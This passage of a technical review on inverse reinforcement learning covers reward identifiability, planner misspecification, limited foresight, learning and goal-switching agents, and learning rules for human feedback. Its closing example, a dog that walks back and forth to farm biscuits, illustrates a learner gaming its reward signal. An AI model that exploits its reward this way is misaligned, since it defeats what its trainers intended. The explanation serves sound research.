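If reaching the target ends the attempt, the soft value of the target is just its own reward. Nobody moves on from the target, so it no longer provides a comparison between its neighbours, but the other states provide enough comparisons to keep D constant. The two sets of rewards now differ by (1 − γ)c in ordinary states and by c at the target.

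With γ = 0.9, one solver might want to reach the target, with a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere, while another dislikes every moment before arriving, with a reward of 0 at the target and −0.1 in every other state. Over a route of n moves, the first solver's total reward is 0.9ⁿ and the second's is 0.9ⁿ − 1. These totals differ by 1 on every route, so the two solvers behave identically. Behaviour therefore does not determine how much the target's reward exceeds the others, which is probably the first thing a reader looks for in a reward map.

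Adding the same amount to all states *including* the target does change behaviour, because longer attempts collect that amount more often. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, therefore treats constant shifts as harmless only in tasks whose length is fixed or otherwise controlled. A convention can remove the remaining freedom. Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in states that end the task. For per-state rewards, fixing the value of the target at zero leaves no constant free, but it also represents every solver as disliking delay.

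### Few visits and many weights

In a real experiment, choice probabilities must be estimated from observed shares. Suppose people in some state chose one move three times and another once. The estimated log-odds are ln 3 = 1.10, with a standard error of about 1.15, so the data hardly show which move they prefer. With 300 and 100 choices, the estimate is the same but the standard error falls to 0.12.

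Errors also accumulate when the analyst compares the soft values of two distant states, because this requires adding up log-odds along a chain of states between them. One rarely visited state makes the whole chain unreliable. In the puzzle, all comparisons between the three large triangles depend on choices at six gateway states: 1110, 1112, 2220, 2221, 0001 and 0002. Efficient solvers often pass through the first four but have little reason to visit the last two. If γ is 0.9 and the estimated values in T2 are all too high by 1 relative to those in T1, the rewards inside T2 are wrong by 0.1, but the rewards at the gateways can be wrong by several times as much. High rewards at gateways are therefore among the less reliable features of a map, even though some of these states have plenty of visits.

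One way to reduce the burden is to estimate fewer numbers. Gupta and colleagues fit the puzzle with a free weight for each of the 81 states, and also with weights for only eight chosen states. Rolland and colleagues prove that a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify when it is inferred from two environments. They also show that the free constant disappears if no combination of the features is constant across the task. The eight-state version meets this condition because the rewards of the other 73 states are fixed at 0, so no constant can be added to them.

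The analyst's choice then determines where rewards can appear. If a solver likes 0110 but it is not on the list, the program can account for the extra visits only by raising the reward of a listed state nearby, such as 1110. A high reward at a listed state may therefore represent the states around it as well.

### The penalty for non-zero rewards

An *L1 penalty* keeps all the weights but charges for their size. The program maximises

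$$\ln P(\text{data}) - \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

where λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Take again the fork at which eight people in ten go left, and hold the reward on the right at 0:

| λ | Predicted share going left | Reward, left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.386 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.847 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 |

The preference vanishes at λ = 3 because eight people went left, three more than the five who would have done so without any preference. With γ = 1, the same rule applies to every state, so a state's weight stays at exactly zero unless its observed and expected numbers of visits differ by more than λ. A penalty on the squares of the weights would shrink them too, but would rarely make one exactly zero.

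The penalty has less effect when there is more data. If 80 people in 100 go left, λ = 2 lowers the reward only from 1.386 to 1.266. With equal penalties, a small group therefore appears to have weaker preferences than a large group that behaves in the same way. The penalty is a third possible reason, besides preference and noise, why one group's inferred rewards are smaller than another's.

Gupta and colleagues chose λ by *five-fold cross-validation*, trying 21 values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. This method divides the data into five parts, fits the rewards to four of them and computes the log-likelihood of the fifth. It repeats this until each part has been held out once, then selects the λ with the highest average log-likelihood. Cross-validation guards against weights that only fit noise, provided that all attempts by one person stay in the same part. Otherwise a person's habits appear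 in both the fitted and the held-out data, and the method can select too weak a penalty. Even with the data split this way, the λ that predicts best may not identify the right non-zero states.

Cross-validation cannot distinguish between rewards that always predict the same behaviour, because they predict held-out data equally well. Any positive λ makes the program select those with the smallest sum of absolute values, but several rewards can tie. At the fork, rewards of 1.386 and 0, of 0 and −1.386, and of 0.693 and −0.693 all have the same sum. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same ambiguity, in which someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

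With more states, usually only one set of rewards that fits the behaviour has the smallest sum of absolute values. If adding a constant to all 81 rewards leaves the behaviour unchanged, that set has a median of zero. Without a penalty on the sum, an algorithm that starts with all rewards at zero ends with rewards that average zero, like the ±0.693 at the fork. A zero in a penalised map of all 81 states therefore means that the state ranks in the middle, not that people were indifferent to it.

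If the attempt ends at the target, the penalty also distinguishes a solver who wants the target from one who dislikes delay. The first has a single reward of 1, so the sum of absolute values is 1. The second has 80 rewards of −0.1, which gives a sum of 8. The penalised program will therefore select the reward function in which the solver wants the target, although the behaviour gives no grounds for preferring either. This result follows from the assumption that few states matter to people, which is reasonable when an experimenter has just told them which state to reach.

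Minimising the sum of absolute values is a practical substitute for minimising the number of non-zero values, which is much harder in general. Shehab and colleagues apply a related idea to rewards that change over time. They look for the rewards that change least often among all those that reproduce a policy exactly, and they found an efficient algorithm that does this without the substitute. They also note that there is generally no consensus on how to choose among the rewards that fit.

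### Watching the same person under different rules

More informative data can replace some of these assumptions. Suppose the same person, with the same rewards, acts in two environments with different transitions or discount factors. In each environment, the reward of a move equals its log-probability plus V(s) − γV(s′), averaged over the possible next states s′. Equating the two expressions gives one equation for each state and move, and the unknowns are the soft values of each state in the two environments. Cao and colleagues prove that these equations determine the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough, even when rewards depend on the move.

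Rolland and colleagues devised a test that a computer can run to check whether behaviour is enough to determine the reward. For n states, the matrix of the equations must have rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of its columns are independent. They generated 100 random tasks with 18 states and five moves, and all of them reached the required rank of 35. On a grid of 100 squares, two environments were enough when 20% of moves went to a random neighbouring square in one and 40% did in the other. Two different discount factors were also enough. These checks assume exact probabilities. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations nearly fail the test, small errors in the estimated probabilities can become large errors in the reward.

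Some changes to the rules would not help identify the reward. If the experimenter forbids the step 1110 → 1112, every remaining move leads where it did before, so the potentials in a shaped reward still cancel. In general, the reward remains ambiguous if non-trivial potentials are consistent with both environments (*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). A new target does not count as a second environment either, because it changes the reward.

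An experimenter could effectively lower the discount factor γ by ending attempts at random. If the program stops the attempt with a probability of 5% after every move, the effect is the same as lowering γ by 5%. Rolland and colleagues show that behaviour under two discount factors identifies rewards that depend on the move, under the same condition that lets behaviour in a single environment identify rewards that depend only on the state. The Tower of Hanoi meets this condition, so an experimenter could test whether people's rewards depend only on the state instead of assuming it.

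A deadline can work in a similar way, since a person's policy changes as the moves run out. Cao and colleagues give a number of moves that is sufficient when each move has only one possible result. It is the distance from the start to the farthest state, plus the product of the lengths of two cycles through the start whose lengths have no common factor. In the puzzle this is 15 + 2 × 3 = 21 moves, if reaching the target does not end the attempt and the value of each final state is known. However, the analyst would need separate move probabilities for every number of moves left, more than 3,000 in total.

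Some rewards cannot be determined from behaviour in any number of environments. Rolland and colleagues tested a grid with wind, in which the walker cannot influence the wind's direction, so its moves are the same whether or not it enjoys a west wind. After four environments with different winds, the inferred reward was still ambiguous, but it led to the right policy under a new wind distribution. The reward was also ambiguous in a model of a firm's investments with 400 states, where the rank was 552 instead of 799. Once they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the data determined it exactly.

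Predicting behaviour in *every* new environment requires knowing the reward more precisely. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that rewards attached to pairs of a state and a move must be known up to a constant, and that knowing them up to shaping is not enough. For example, the potential of 10 at 1110 adds a bonus of 9 for shifting the smallest disk to peg 1 in the state 0110. If a modified puzzle sent the disk to another peg, the analyst would still credit the move with the bonus and predict it far too often.

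All these remedies require the person's rewards to stay the same across environments. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one person whose surroundings change while their goals do not, and who adapts fully to each change. That may be realistic for an experienced investor, but a beginner at the Tower of Hanoi learns during the first environment, so their way of solving the puzzle has changed by the second.

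## People who plan only a few steps ahead or are still learning

The maximum-entropy model assumes that people weigh every future consequence of a move and choose better moves exponentially more often. A beginner at the Tower of Hanoi may see only two or three moves ahead, and may understand the puzzle better on the tenth attempt than on the first. If the analyst models the person's planning incorrectly, the fitted rewards will be distorted to compensate for the error.

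Suppose a hungry walker comes to a fork. The left path leads to a snack bar (reward 1). The right path leads to an alley (reward 0), where the walker can go on to either a restaurant (reward 3) or an empty yard (reward 0). The walk ends at the snack bar, the restaurant or the yard, and γ is 1. A soft-optimal walker values the alley at ln(e³ + e⁰) = 3.05 and so enters it 89% of the time. A walker who looks only one move ahead compares the snack bar's 1 with the alley's 0 and enters the alley only 27% of the time, but once there goes on to the restaurant 95% of the time.

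An analyst who assumes full foresight must now explain why someone who likes the restaurant so much avoids the way to it. If the other three rewards keep their true values, the alley's reward must be −3.05. Lowering the rewards of the restaurant and the yard by 3.05 each fits equally well, but then the restaurant seems to be worth less than the snack bar. The walker does not dislike the alley, and more data would make the wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

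### Planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can output the same policy whatever reward function it receives.

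Suppose a solver at 1110 needs to reach 1112 but always shifts the smallest disk instead of the largest. The solver may want the target and plan badly. But the solver may also want nothing and make these moves regardless, enjoy each move for its own sake and look no further than the next one, or detest the moves and always pick the worst one available. More generally, every explanation has an alternative that fits the behaviour equally well, in which the person has the opposite reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. Observing the person in more environments can remove some of the ambiguities in the previous section, but not this one, because suitable planners can reproduce the behaviour in every environment.

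Preferring simpler explanations does not reliably exclude such contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Running the planner on the reward yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The strange pairs need little more than the policy plus a few instructions, so they are close to the minimum. Reversing two signs also takes few instructions, so the mirror image of the true explanation is about as simple as the true one. These results hold for programming languages that can express such operations briefly.

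Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the policy, because it has to include the size of every human bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. It is harder to show that the true explanation is complex than that the strange ones are simple, but the mirror image alone is enough to show that choosing the simplest explanation cannot determine what a person wants.

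In practice, researchers settle this by making an assumption about how people plan or what they are likely to want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and infer that people must share some of them, since they often agree about what others want and where others go wrong.

When an experiment announces the target, the analyst has an unusual choice between assuming how people plan and assuming what they want. Gupta and colleagues fix the planner and estimate the reward of each state. They could instead have fixed the reward at 1 for the target and 0 elsewhere, and estimated how people plan. A high reward at the gateway 1110 in the first analysis might correspond, in the second, to a solver who cannot plan as far ahead as the target and heads for the gateway first.

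### Planners that are slightly wrong

Analysts are more likely to assume a planner that is roughly right than one that seeks the worst outcome. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the assumed planner are harmless. In their framework, a planner g turns the person's true reward R* into behaviour, while the analyst assumes a planner f and so infers a reward R that satisfies f(R) = g(R*). The error is harmless if R and R* always have the same best policies or, under a stricter definition, if they always rank all policies in the same order.

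The comparison covers three planners. The first always makes a best move. The second, the *Boltzmann-rational* planner, makes each move with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the move's ordinary long-run value under the best policy and β measures how consistently the person chooses. The third, the maximum-causal-entropy planner, uses softened values instead of Q.

| Planner the analyst assumes | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
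|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | any, if the best moves remain the most probable and every move has some probability | a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple description | a wrong weight on entropy |

Assuming the wrong amount of noise in the maximum-entropy model thus only rescales the rewards, but if people deviate from the model in another way, there is no general guarantee that the ranking is right. The Boltzmann-rational model can identify the best policies under a weaker condition, which is that people choose the best move more often than any other. A soft-optimal person may not meet even this condition, because the softened value of a mediocre branch rises with the number of ways to continue from it.

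None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor (γ) or wrong transitions. Skalse and Abate find the sensitivity to γ surprising, because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. If the person's γ is 0.99 and the analyst uses 0.9, each inferred per-state reward in the puzzle includes an extra tenth of the state's long-run value, plus a constant. Two states with equal rewards but long-run values of 5 and 2 then appear to differ in reward by 0.3.

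There are exceptions when the analyst already knows a lot about the reward. If only one transition has a non-zero reward, γ doesn't affect which policies are best. It also doesn't matter for a solver who cares only about reaching the target, since the shortest route is best for every γ between 0 and 1. But on a map with 81 free rewards, γ can change which policies are best.

These results treat two rewards as either equivalent or not, so a tiny error counts as much as a disastrous one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures a distance between 0 and 1, after removing differences due to shaping and scale. Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies identically, and a reward and its opposite are at distance 1. The ordinary distance between reward values would be misleading, because two rewards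 close to zero can be near each other and still rank policies in opposite orders. The analysis suggests that very mild errors in the planner can cause very large errors in the reward.

This can happen with rare moves. Suppose a solver with two options chooses the worse move 0.1% of the time, but slips of the hand raise the figure to 1%. The slips change the policy by less than one percentage point, but they change the log-odds by 2.3, which is more than the gap of 1.386 between a move chosen by eight people in ten and one chosen by two in ten.

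### Foresight of a few steps

A more accurate model of how people plan should reduce such errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites experimental evidence that people plan less deeply under time pressure and may stop thinking about a sequence of moves when it leads to a large loss. A single planning depth per person would miss these changes, so the paper's model lets the depth vary from state to state.

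Their method extends adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which two programs train against each other. One program imitates people. The other learns to distinguish its moves from theirs, and the score it uses for this serves as the reward. Kim and colleagues make three changes:

1. All planning depths share one reward function, without a shaping term. When such a term is added up over a limited number of steps, it leaves behind a value for the last state reached, which depends on the depth.
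2. Each depth h has its own policy, πʰ. In training this policy, the program counts rewards explicitly for h steps and relies on a learned estimate of everything that follows.
3. A further program, the router, assigns a probability to each depth in each state. It learns these probabilities from people's moves after the other training has finished.

The final policy is a mixture:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_h p(h\mid s)\,\pi^h(a\mid s)$$

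If depths 2 and 10 have equal weight in a state, and their policies step forward with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, the mixture steps forward with probability 0.6. Limiting the depth is different from lowering the discount factor, which shrinks distant rewards gradually and never cuts off the explicit sum. But because of the learned estimate, even the depth-2 policy takes some account of the distant future, so it is less short-sighted than the walker at the fork.

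Kim and colleagues applied the method to two simulated road tasks. In one, 52 participants guided a pedestrian across traffic within 30 seconds. They earned points for moving forward and finishing early, and lost points for collisions. In the other, 47 participants drove along a three-lane highway until they crashed, ran out of fuel or had overtaken every car. They earned points more quickly at higher speeds. The planning depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for pedestrians, and 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds, for drivers. The researchers held back 8 of the 40 street maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios for testing. Accuracy is the share of moves in which the participant chose the action to which the model gave the highest probability.

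| Model | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial method | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One limited depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Several depths, mixed in fixed proportions within an episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Several depths, mixed according to the state | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Imitation without a reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |
| Rule based on the time to a collision | 0.485 | 0.794 |

On the crossing task, most of the gain came with the switch to one limited depth, which also removed the shaping term. On the highway, the largest gain came from letting the mixture depend on the state. This may reflect changing foresight, but it also makes the model more flexible. Imitation without a reward predicted moves better than any model with a reward, as did a simple collision rule on the highway. The case for the new method therefore depends on whether its reward and depths describe what people value and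 how far ahead they plan.

The inferred reward hardly depended on the assumption about planning. Within participants, the rewards from the new and the standard method had an average correlation of about 0.75 on the crossing and 0.86 on the highway. For comparison, two training runs of the same method gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 on the crossing and 0.83 to 0.88 on the highway. This is less worrying than the theory of Skalse and Abate might suggest, but two similar rewards can both be wrong, and the participants' true rewards are unknown.

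Kim and colleagues divided the crossing situations into ten types by position on the road and distance to the nearest car. The reward favoured stepping forward over standing still in all ten, but in six of them participants stood still more often than they stepped forward. Inferring their goals directly from their moves would have suggested that they preferred standing still.

Kim and colleagues compared the inferred depths with questionnaires to test whether they reflect people's traits. On the crossing task, the depths of more anxious participants varied less (correlation −0.295, p = 0.033), but with task score held constant, the correlation weakened to −0.225 and was no longer significant (p = 0.108). They also compared motor impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking, with the change in depth near a vehicle. With score held constant, the correlation was +0.423 on the highway (p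 = 0.003) and −0.245 on the crossing (p = 0.080). The signs differ because drivers on average shifted to deeper policies near a vehicle and pedestrians to shallower ones, so in both tasks more impulsive people tended to shift further in the usual direction. The highway correlation is the strongest of the four, but it relies on an unstable measure, whose agreement between training runs was only 0.17 to 0.28. Kim and colleagues averaged over the runs and suggest that a better test would be to change people's foresight deliberately, for example by putting them under time pressure.

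### Inferring rewards from a learner

Kim and colleagues let planning vary between situations but not with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner who sees the reward of each move after making it and gradually improves. An observer sees only the moves and has to estimate the rewards. How well the observer can do this depends on what they can assume about how the learner learns.

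One assumption is that the learner has *no regret* in the long run. In a task with a single repeated choice, regret is the total reward of always making the best move, minus the learner's actual total:

$$\text{Regret}_T = T\,r_{\text{best}} - \big(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\big)$$

Here r_best is the reward of the best move, and r₁ to r_T are the rewards of the moves the learner made.

A no-regret learner's total regret may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of choices T. If it stays below √T, for instance, the learner loses on average at most 0.1 per choice over the first 100 choices and at most 0.01 over the first 10,000. In tasks with several states, regret compares the learner with the best policy, starting again from the beginning.

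Under this assumption, an observer can learn only which move is best. Suppose a learner always makes the same move. Its regret is zero if that move is worth 1 and all others 0, but also if all moves are worth the same. No observer can distinguish these cases, so any method of estimating the rewards will be wrong by a fixed amount at every step in at least one of them. To find a good move, the observer can simply predict that the learner's latest move is the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1, someone who acted on these predictions would lose at most 1 more than the learner's regret. With several states, the extra loss is at most the number of states.

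The other assumption is that the learner converges to a Boltzmann policy. The learner keeps an estimate of the rewards and makes each move with probability proportional to exp(β × estimated reward). The estimates approach the true rewards, so the sum of their errors also grows more slowly than T. Such a learner never stops making mistakes, but it makes those that lose more reward less often. An observer can therefore learn about the inferior moves from how often the learner makes them, whereas a no-regret learner may never try them.

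Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the observer can then estimate the rewards simply by taking the logarithm of each move's share of the learner's choices so far and dividing by β. Suppose there are two moves and β is 1. The learner chooses at random 100 times and then makes the better move 80% of the time, so the true gap in reward is ln 4 = 1.386. After 200 choices, the better move's overall share is 65% and the estimated gap is 0.62. The estimate rises to 1.21 after 1,000 choices and 1.37 after 10,000, as the early random choices make up a smaller share of the total.

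In tasks with several states, the same counts, taken separately in each state, give estimates of the long-run values Q. The estimates require every move to have occurred at least once, and their error bound gets worse when some move is rare. The sum of the values in each state has to be fixed by assumption, because the shares show only how the moves in a state compare. Inferring per-state rewards from these values involves the same ambiguities as for someone who has finished learning.

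| What the observer wants to know | No-regret learner | Learner converging to a Boltzmann policy |
|---|---|---|
| A move or policy that is nearly best | possible | conjectured |
| The choice probabilities the true reward implies | impossible | conjectured |
| The rewards or long-run values themselves | impossible | possible |

Accurate rewards lead to good choices, but the proved guarantee depends on the rarest move, so the easier goals in the last column are still open. The conjectured bound for the choice probabilities would not depend on it, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this bound would also imply a bound for the best move.

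An experiment with people yields far fewer than 10,000 choices per state. An analyst can instead discard early attempts, as Gupta and colleagues did by using only trials 6 to 10. In the example with two moves, dropping the first 100 choices would remove the bias, but only because learning in that example stops abruptly. A person who is still improving in the tenth attempt has no stable policy to estimate. People may also never converge to the true values. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their Boltzmann learner doesn't capture people's limited ability to calculate.

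### Rewards that change over time

So far the reward has stayed fixed while the person improved. Researchers who study animals often assume instead that the animal plans as modelled but wants different things at different times. A mouse in a maze may look for water, explore and then go home.

In 2022, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, extended the maximum-entropy method to this situation. They describe the reward at time t as a weighted sum of a few *goal maps*, each of which assigns a number to every place:

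$$r_t(s)=\alpha_1(t)\,u_1(s)+\alpha_2(t)\,u_2(s)+\dots$$

The maps u stay the same, and the weights α drift in small random steps. For example, as a mouse drinks, the weight of a map that peaks at the water could gradually fall while the weight of a map that peaks at the exit rises.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume instead that an animal switches suddenly between a small number of intentions, each with its own reward function. At every step, the animal keeps its intention or changes to another with fixed probabilities. The algorithm estimates how likely each intention is at each moment, fits each intention's reward function to the moves assigned to it, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilise.

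Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods on recordings of mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. Ten mice had been short of water, and they headed for the water first and the entrance later. Their behaviour fitted two intentions, which Zhu and colleagues named "thirsty" and "tired". Ten others had enough water, and their intentions looked like "exploring" and "tired". The method with sudden switches predicted held-out behaviour better in both groups, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that intentions change in steps. But one method also assumes a Boltzmann-rational planner and the other a maximum-entropy planner, and in a simulation the method of Zhu and colleagues predicted better even when both had only one intention. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the planner or the fitting procedure.

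In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) defend models of smooth change, arguing that a single label per moment creates artificial boundaries. A mouse grooming its side, for example, may be grooming and turning at once. They describe behaviour as a changing mixture of components and use this mixture to recover a changing reward.

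A third approach assumes nothing about how rewards change except that they change rarely. Some such assumption is needed because a reward that may change at every step can explain any policy in infinitely many ways. The algorithm of Shehab and colleagues finds the explanation with the fewest switches by working backwards from the last step. It looks for the longest final stretch that a single reward can explain, marks a switch where that stretch begins, and repeats the search on the earlier steps. The algorithm also assumes that people choose soft-optimally throughout, so an improvement in planning can show up as a switch in reward.

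An animal can also appear to change goals because the model's state leaves something out. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) fits three intentions to the thirsty mice in the labyrinth and lets switches depend on recent history. It reports that a mouse could collect water at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that drinks and leaves may therefore want water as much as before but know that none is available. If the state included the time since the last drink, one unchanging reward could explain both the approach and the departure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) likewise lets rewards depend on what the animal has done before.

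### Changed reward or improved skill

Another experiment that Zhu and colleagues analysed shows how easily the two can be confused. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the water moved to the other spout once a mouse was choosing well. The analysis found three intentions. In "exploitation", mice stayed with a spout that had just given water and otherwise tended to switch, and they chose correctly 86% of the time. In "exploration", which appeared mainly just after the water had moved, they tended to switch whether or not they had just received water, and chose correctly 56% of the time. In "disengaged", they chose at random after an error. Each intention has its own reward function, but the mice presumably wanted water throughout, and it was their knowledge that changed after the water moved.

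The same question arises for *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which inferred how the internal rewards of mice changed as they learned a labyrinth with cues. Its models predicted held-out moves, but a model can do that even if it mistakes better planning for a change in reward. If the walker at the fork learns to look two moves ahead, visits to the alley rise from 27% to 89%. An analyst who assumes full foresight throughout will infer that the alley's reward rose from −3.05 to 0. These inferred rewards predict the walker's behaviour perfectly at both stages, although what the walker wants never changed.

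When a person's choices become more consistent, or less noisy, the improvement is fairly easy to recognise because it only scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor. Planning further ahead also changes the rewards' relative sizes, as in the fork example, so such a change doesn't prove that the person's goals have changed.

An analyst could also fit two models and see which better predicts new attempts. One model would have a fixed reward and improving foresight, and the other would have fixed foresight and a changing reward. This comparison can be informative if both models are tightly restricted. Without restrictions, Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies, and either model can produce the same predictions as the other.

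Experiments can separate the explanations more directly by removing the need to plan. Suppose the walk now ends after one move, to either the alley or another place with a reward of 0. The short-sighted walker enters the alley half the time, while someone with a real aversion of −3.05 does so less than 5% of the time. In the Tower of Hanoi, an experimenter could start people at 0110, end the attempt after a single move, and see whether they prefer 1110 to 2110 and 0210. People who value the gateway only as a way to the target have no reason to prefer it. If the preference appears in these short attempts as people gain experience, the gateway may have become rewarding in itself. If the change appears only in full attempts, greater skill is the likelier explanation. However, a practised solver may move to 1110 out of habit, which the experimenter could mistake for finding it rewarding.

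## What "good move" and "bad move" can mean

Hearing "good move" may change how a solver plays, depending on what they take the comment to mean. They may enjoy praise and look for moves that bring more of it. They may take the comment as a judgement of where the move leads or of how it compares with their usual play, or as confirmation that the move was right. Computer scientists have written learning programs for all four readings, so we can work out how a learner would behave under each.

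### Four learning rules

Suppose a learner has three legal moves in some state and no preference among them. It makes one, the teacher says "good move", and the program records the comment as f = 2. The learning rate α, which sets how far one comment shifts the learner's estimates, is 0.5.

A learner may treat f as a *reward* to accumulate. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, does this with the rule

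$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[f + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

If γ is 0.9 and the learner expects praise worth 3 from the next state onward, the value of the move rises from 0 to 0.5 × (2 + 2.7) = 2.35. More than half of the increase comes from praise the learner expects later. A move can therefore gain value because it leads to a state where praise is easy to get, even if the teacher never approved of the move itself.

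TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008 and developed further in 2009, treats f as an estimate of *long-run value*. According to Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, it assumes that the teacher has a policy in mind and has already taken the later consequences of the move into account. The program fits an estimate Ĥ to all the feedback so far and picks the move with the highest estimate:

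$$\hat H = \arg\min_{H} \sum_t \big[H(s_t,a_t) - f_t\big]^2, \qquad a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a')$$

If we store a separate estimate for every move in every state, we can update each one step by step with Ĥ ← Ĥ + α(f − Ĥ), which doesn't use the next state. In the example, this rule takes the estimate from 0 to 1.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) treats f as the *advantage* of the move under the learner's current policy. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, gave it a rule that changes the parameters θ of the policy directly:

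$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Suppose each move has its own parameter, and the learner chooses moves with probability proportional to the exponential of that parameter. Praise then raises the parameter of the praised move by αf(1 − π(a|s)) and lowers that of every other move b by αf π(b|s). In the example, the praised move's parameter rises by 0.67 and the others each fall by 0.33, which raises the probability of the praised move from 33% to 58%.

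Advise, which Shane Griffith and colleagues published in 2013, treats the comment as a *label* that says whether the move was right. It counts the "right" labels for a move, subtracts the "wrong" ones, and calls the result Δ. If the teacher's labels are correct with probability C, the probability that the move is a good one is

$$P_c(a) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With C = 0.8, one "right" gives 0.80, two give 0.94, and one "right" plus one "wrong" gives 0.50. The learner multiplies each move's number by the probability it would have given that move from its own experience, then rescales the products to add up to 1. If the learner has no experience, the praised move in the example gets 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 44%. Only the sign of the comment matters, so +2 has the same effect as +1. Nothing in this formula accumulates over later moves, although Zhang and colleagues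 list Advise among the methods that treat feedback as a reward.

The four learners also react differently when a teacher praises less as the learner improves:

| Reading | Praise for a familiar move falls from +2 to +0.5 | The teacher stops commenting |
|---|---|---|
| Reward (Q-learning) | the move loses value | the move loses value |
| Long-run value (TAMER) | the estimate falls, so another move may overtake it | no change |
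| Advantage (COACH) | the move still becomes more likely, but more slowly | no change |
| Label (Advise) | same effect as before | no change |

The right-hand column poses a problem for the reward reading when the learners are human. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) give the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences, and who keeps writing them after graduating, when the mentor no longer reads the work. Someone who wrote that way only for the praise would gradually stop, just as a forager stops visiting a tree that no longer bears fruit.

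### Praise that depends on the learner

The advantage reading implies that a teacher should judge the same move differently in different learners. Suppose three moves have long-run values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The middle move has an advantage of +0.3 for a learner who always makes the worst move, so the teacher should praise it, but an advantage of −0.2 for a learner who always makes the best move, so the teacher should criticise it.

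MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's feedback on a move depends on the learner's earlier behaviour. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the first two rounds, depending on the participant's group, the dog walked straight through the forbidden squares ("bad"), took an allowed but roundabout route ("alright"), or took the shortest allowed route ("good"). In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave its first step an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. All participants saw the same step, so the difference must come from what the dog had done before.

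TAMER and Advise both assume that feedback on an action does not depend on how the learner usually behaves. The results do not fit the advantage reading perfectly either. If a dog always takes the roundabout route, taking it again is no better or worse than its usual behaviour, so the step has an advantage of zero. Yet this step received the harshest average judgement of the three cases. Those participants may have been punishing the dog for failing to improve.

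### The dog that walks back and forth

The reward reading has a more serious weakness. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a dog called Fido, whose owner wants him to walk along a path to the house and gives him a biscuit for every step in the right direction. If Fido wants as many biscuits as possible, he will learn to walk back and forth along the path and never go inside.

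Suppose a biscuit is worth 1, a step backwards is worth 0, γ is 0.9, and the training ends when Fido enters the house. On the last tile before the door, going inside earns Fido one biscuit, worth 1. Stepping back and forward again for ever earns 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, which is about 4.74. The owner can prevent this by giving a biscuit only for entering the house, or by giving every backward step a reward of −0.71 or lower. If Fido instead treated biscuits as labels, he would go inside, because the owner had marked every forward step as right.

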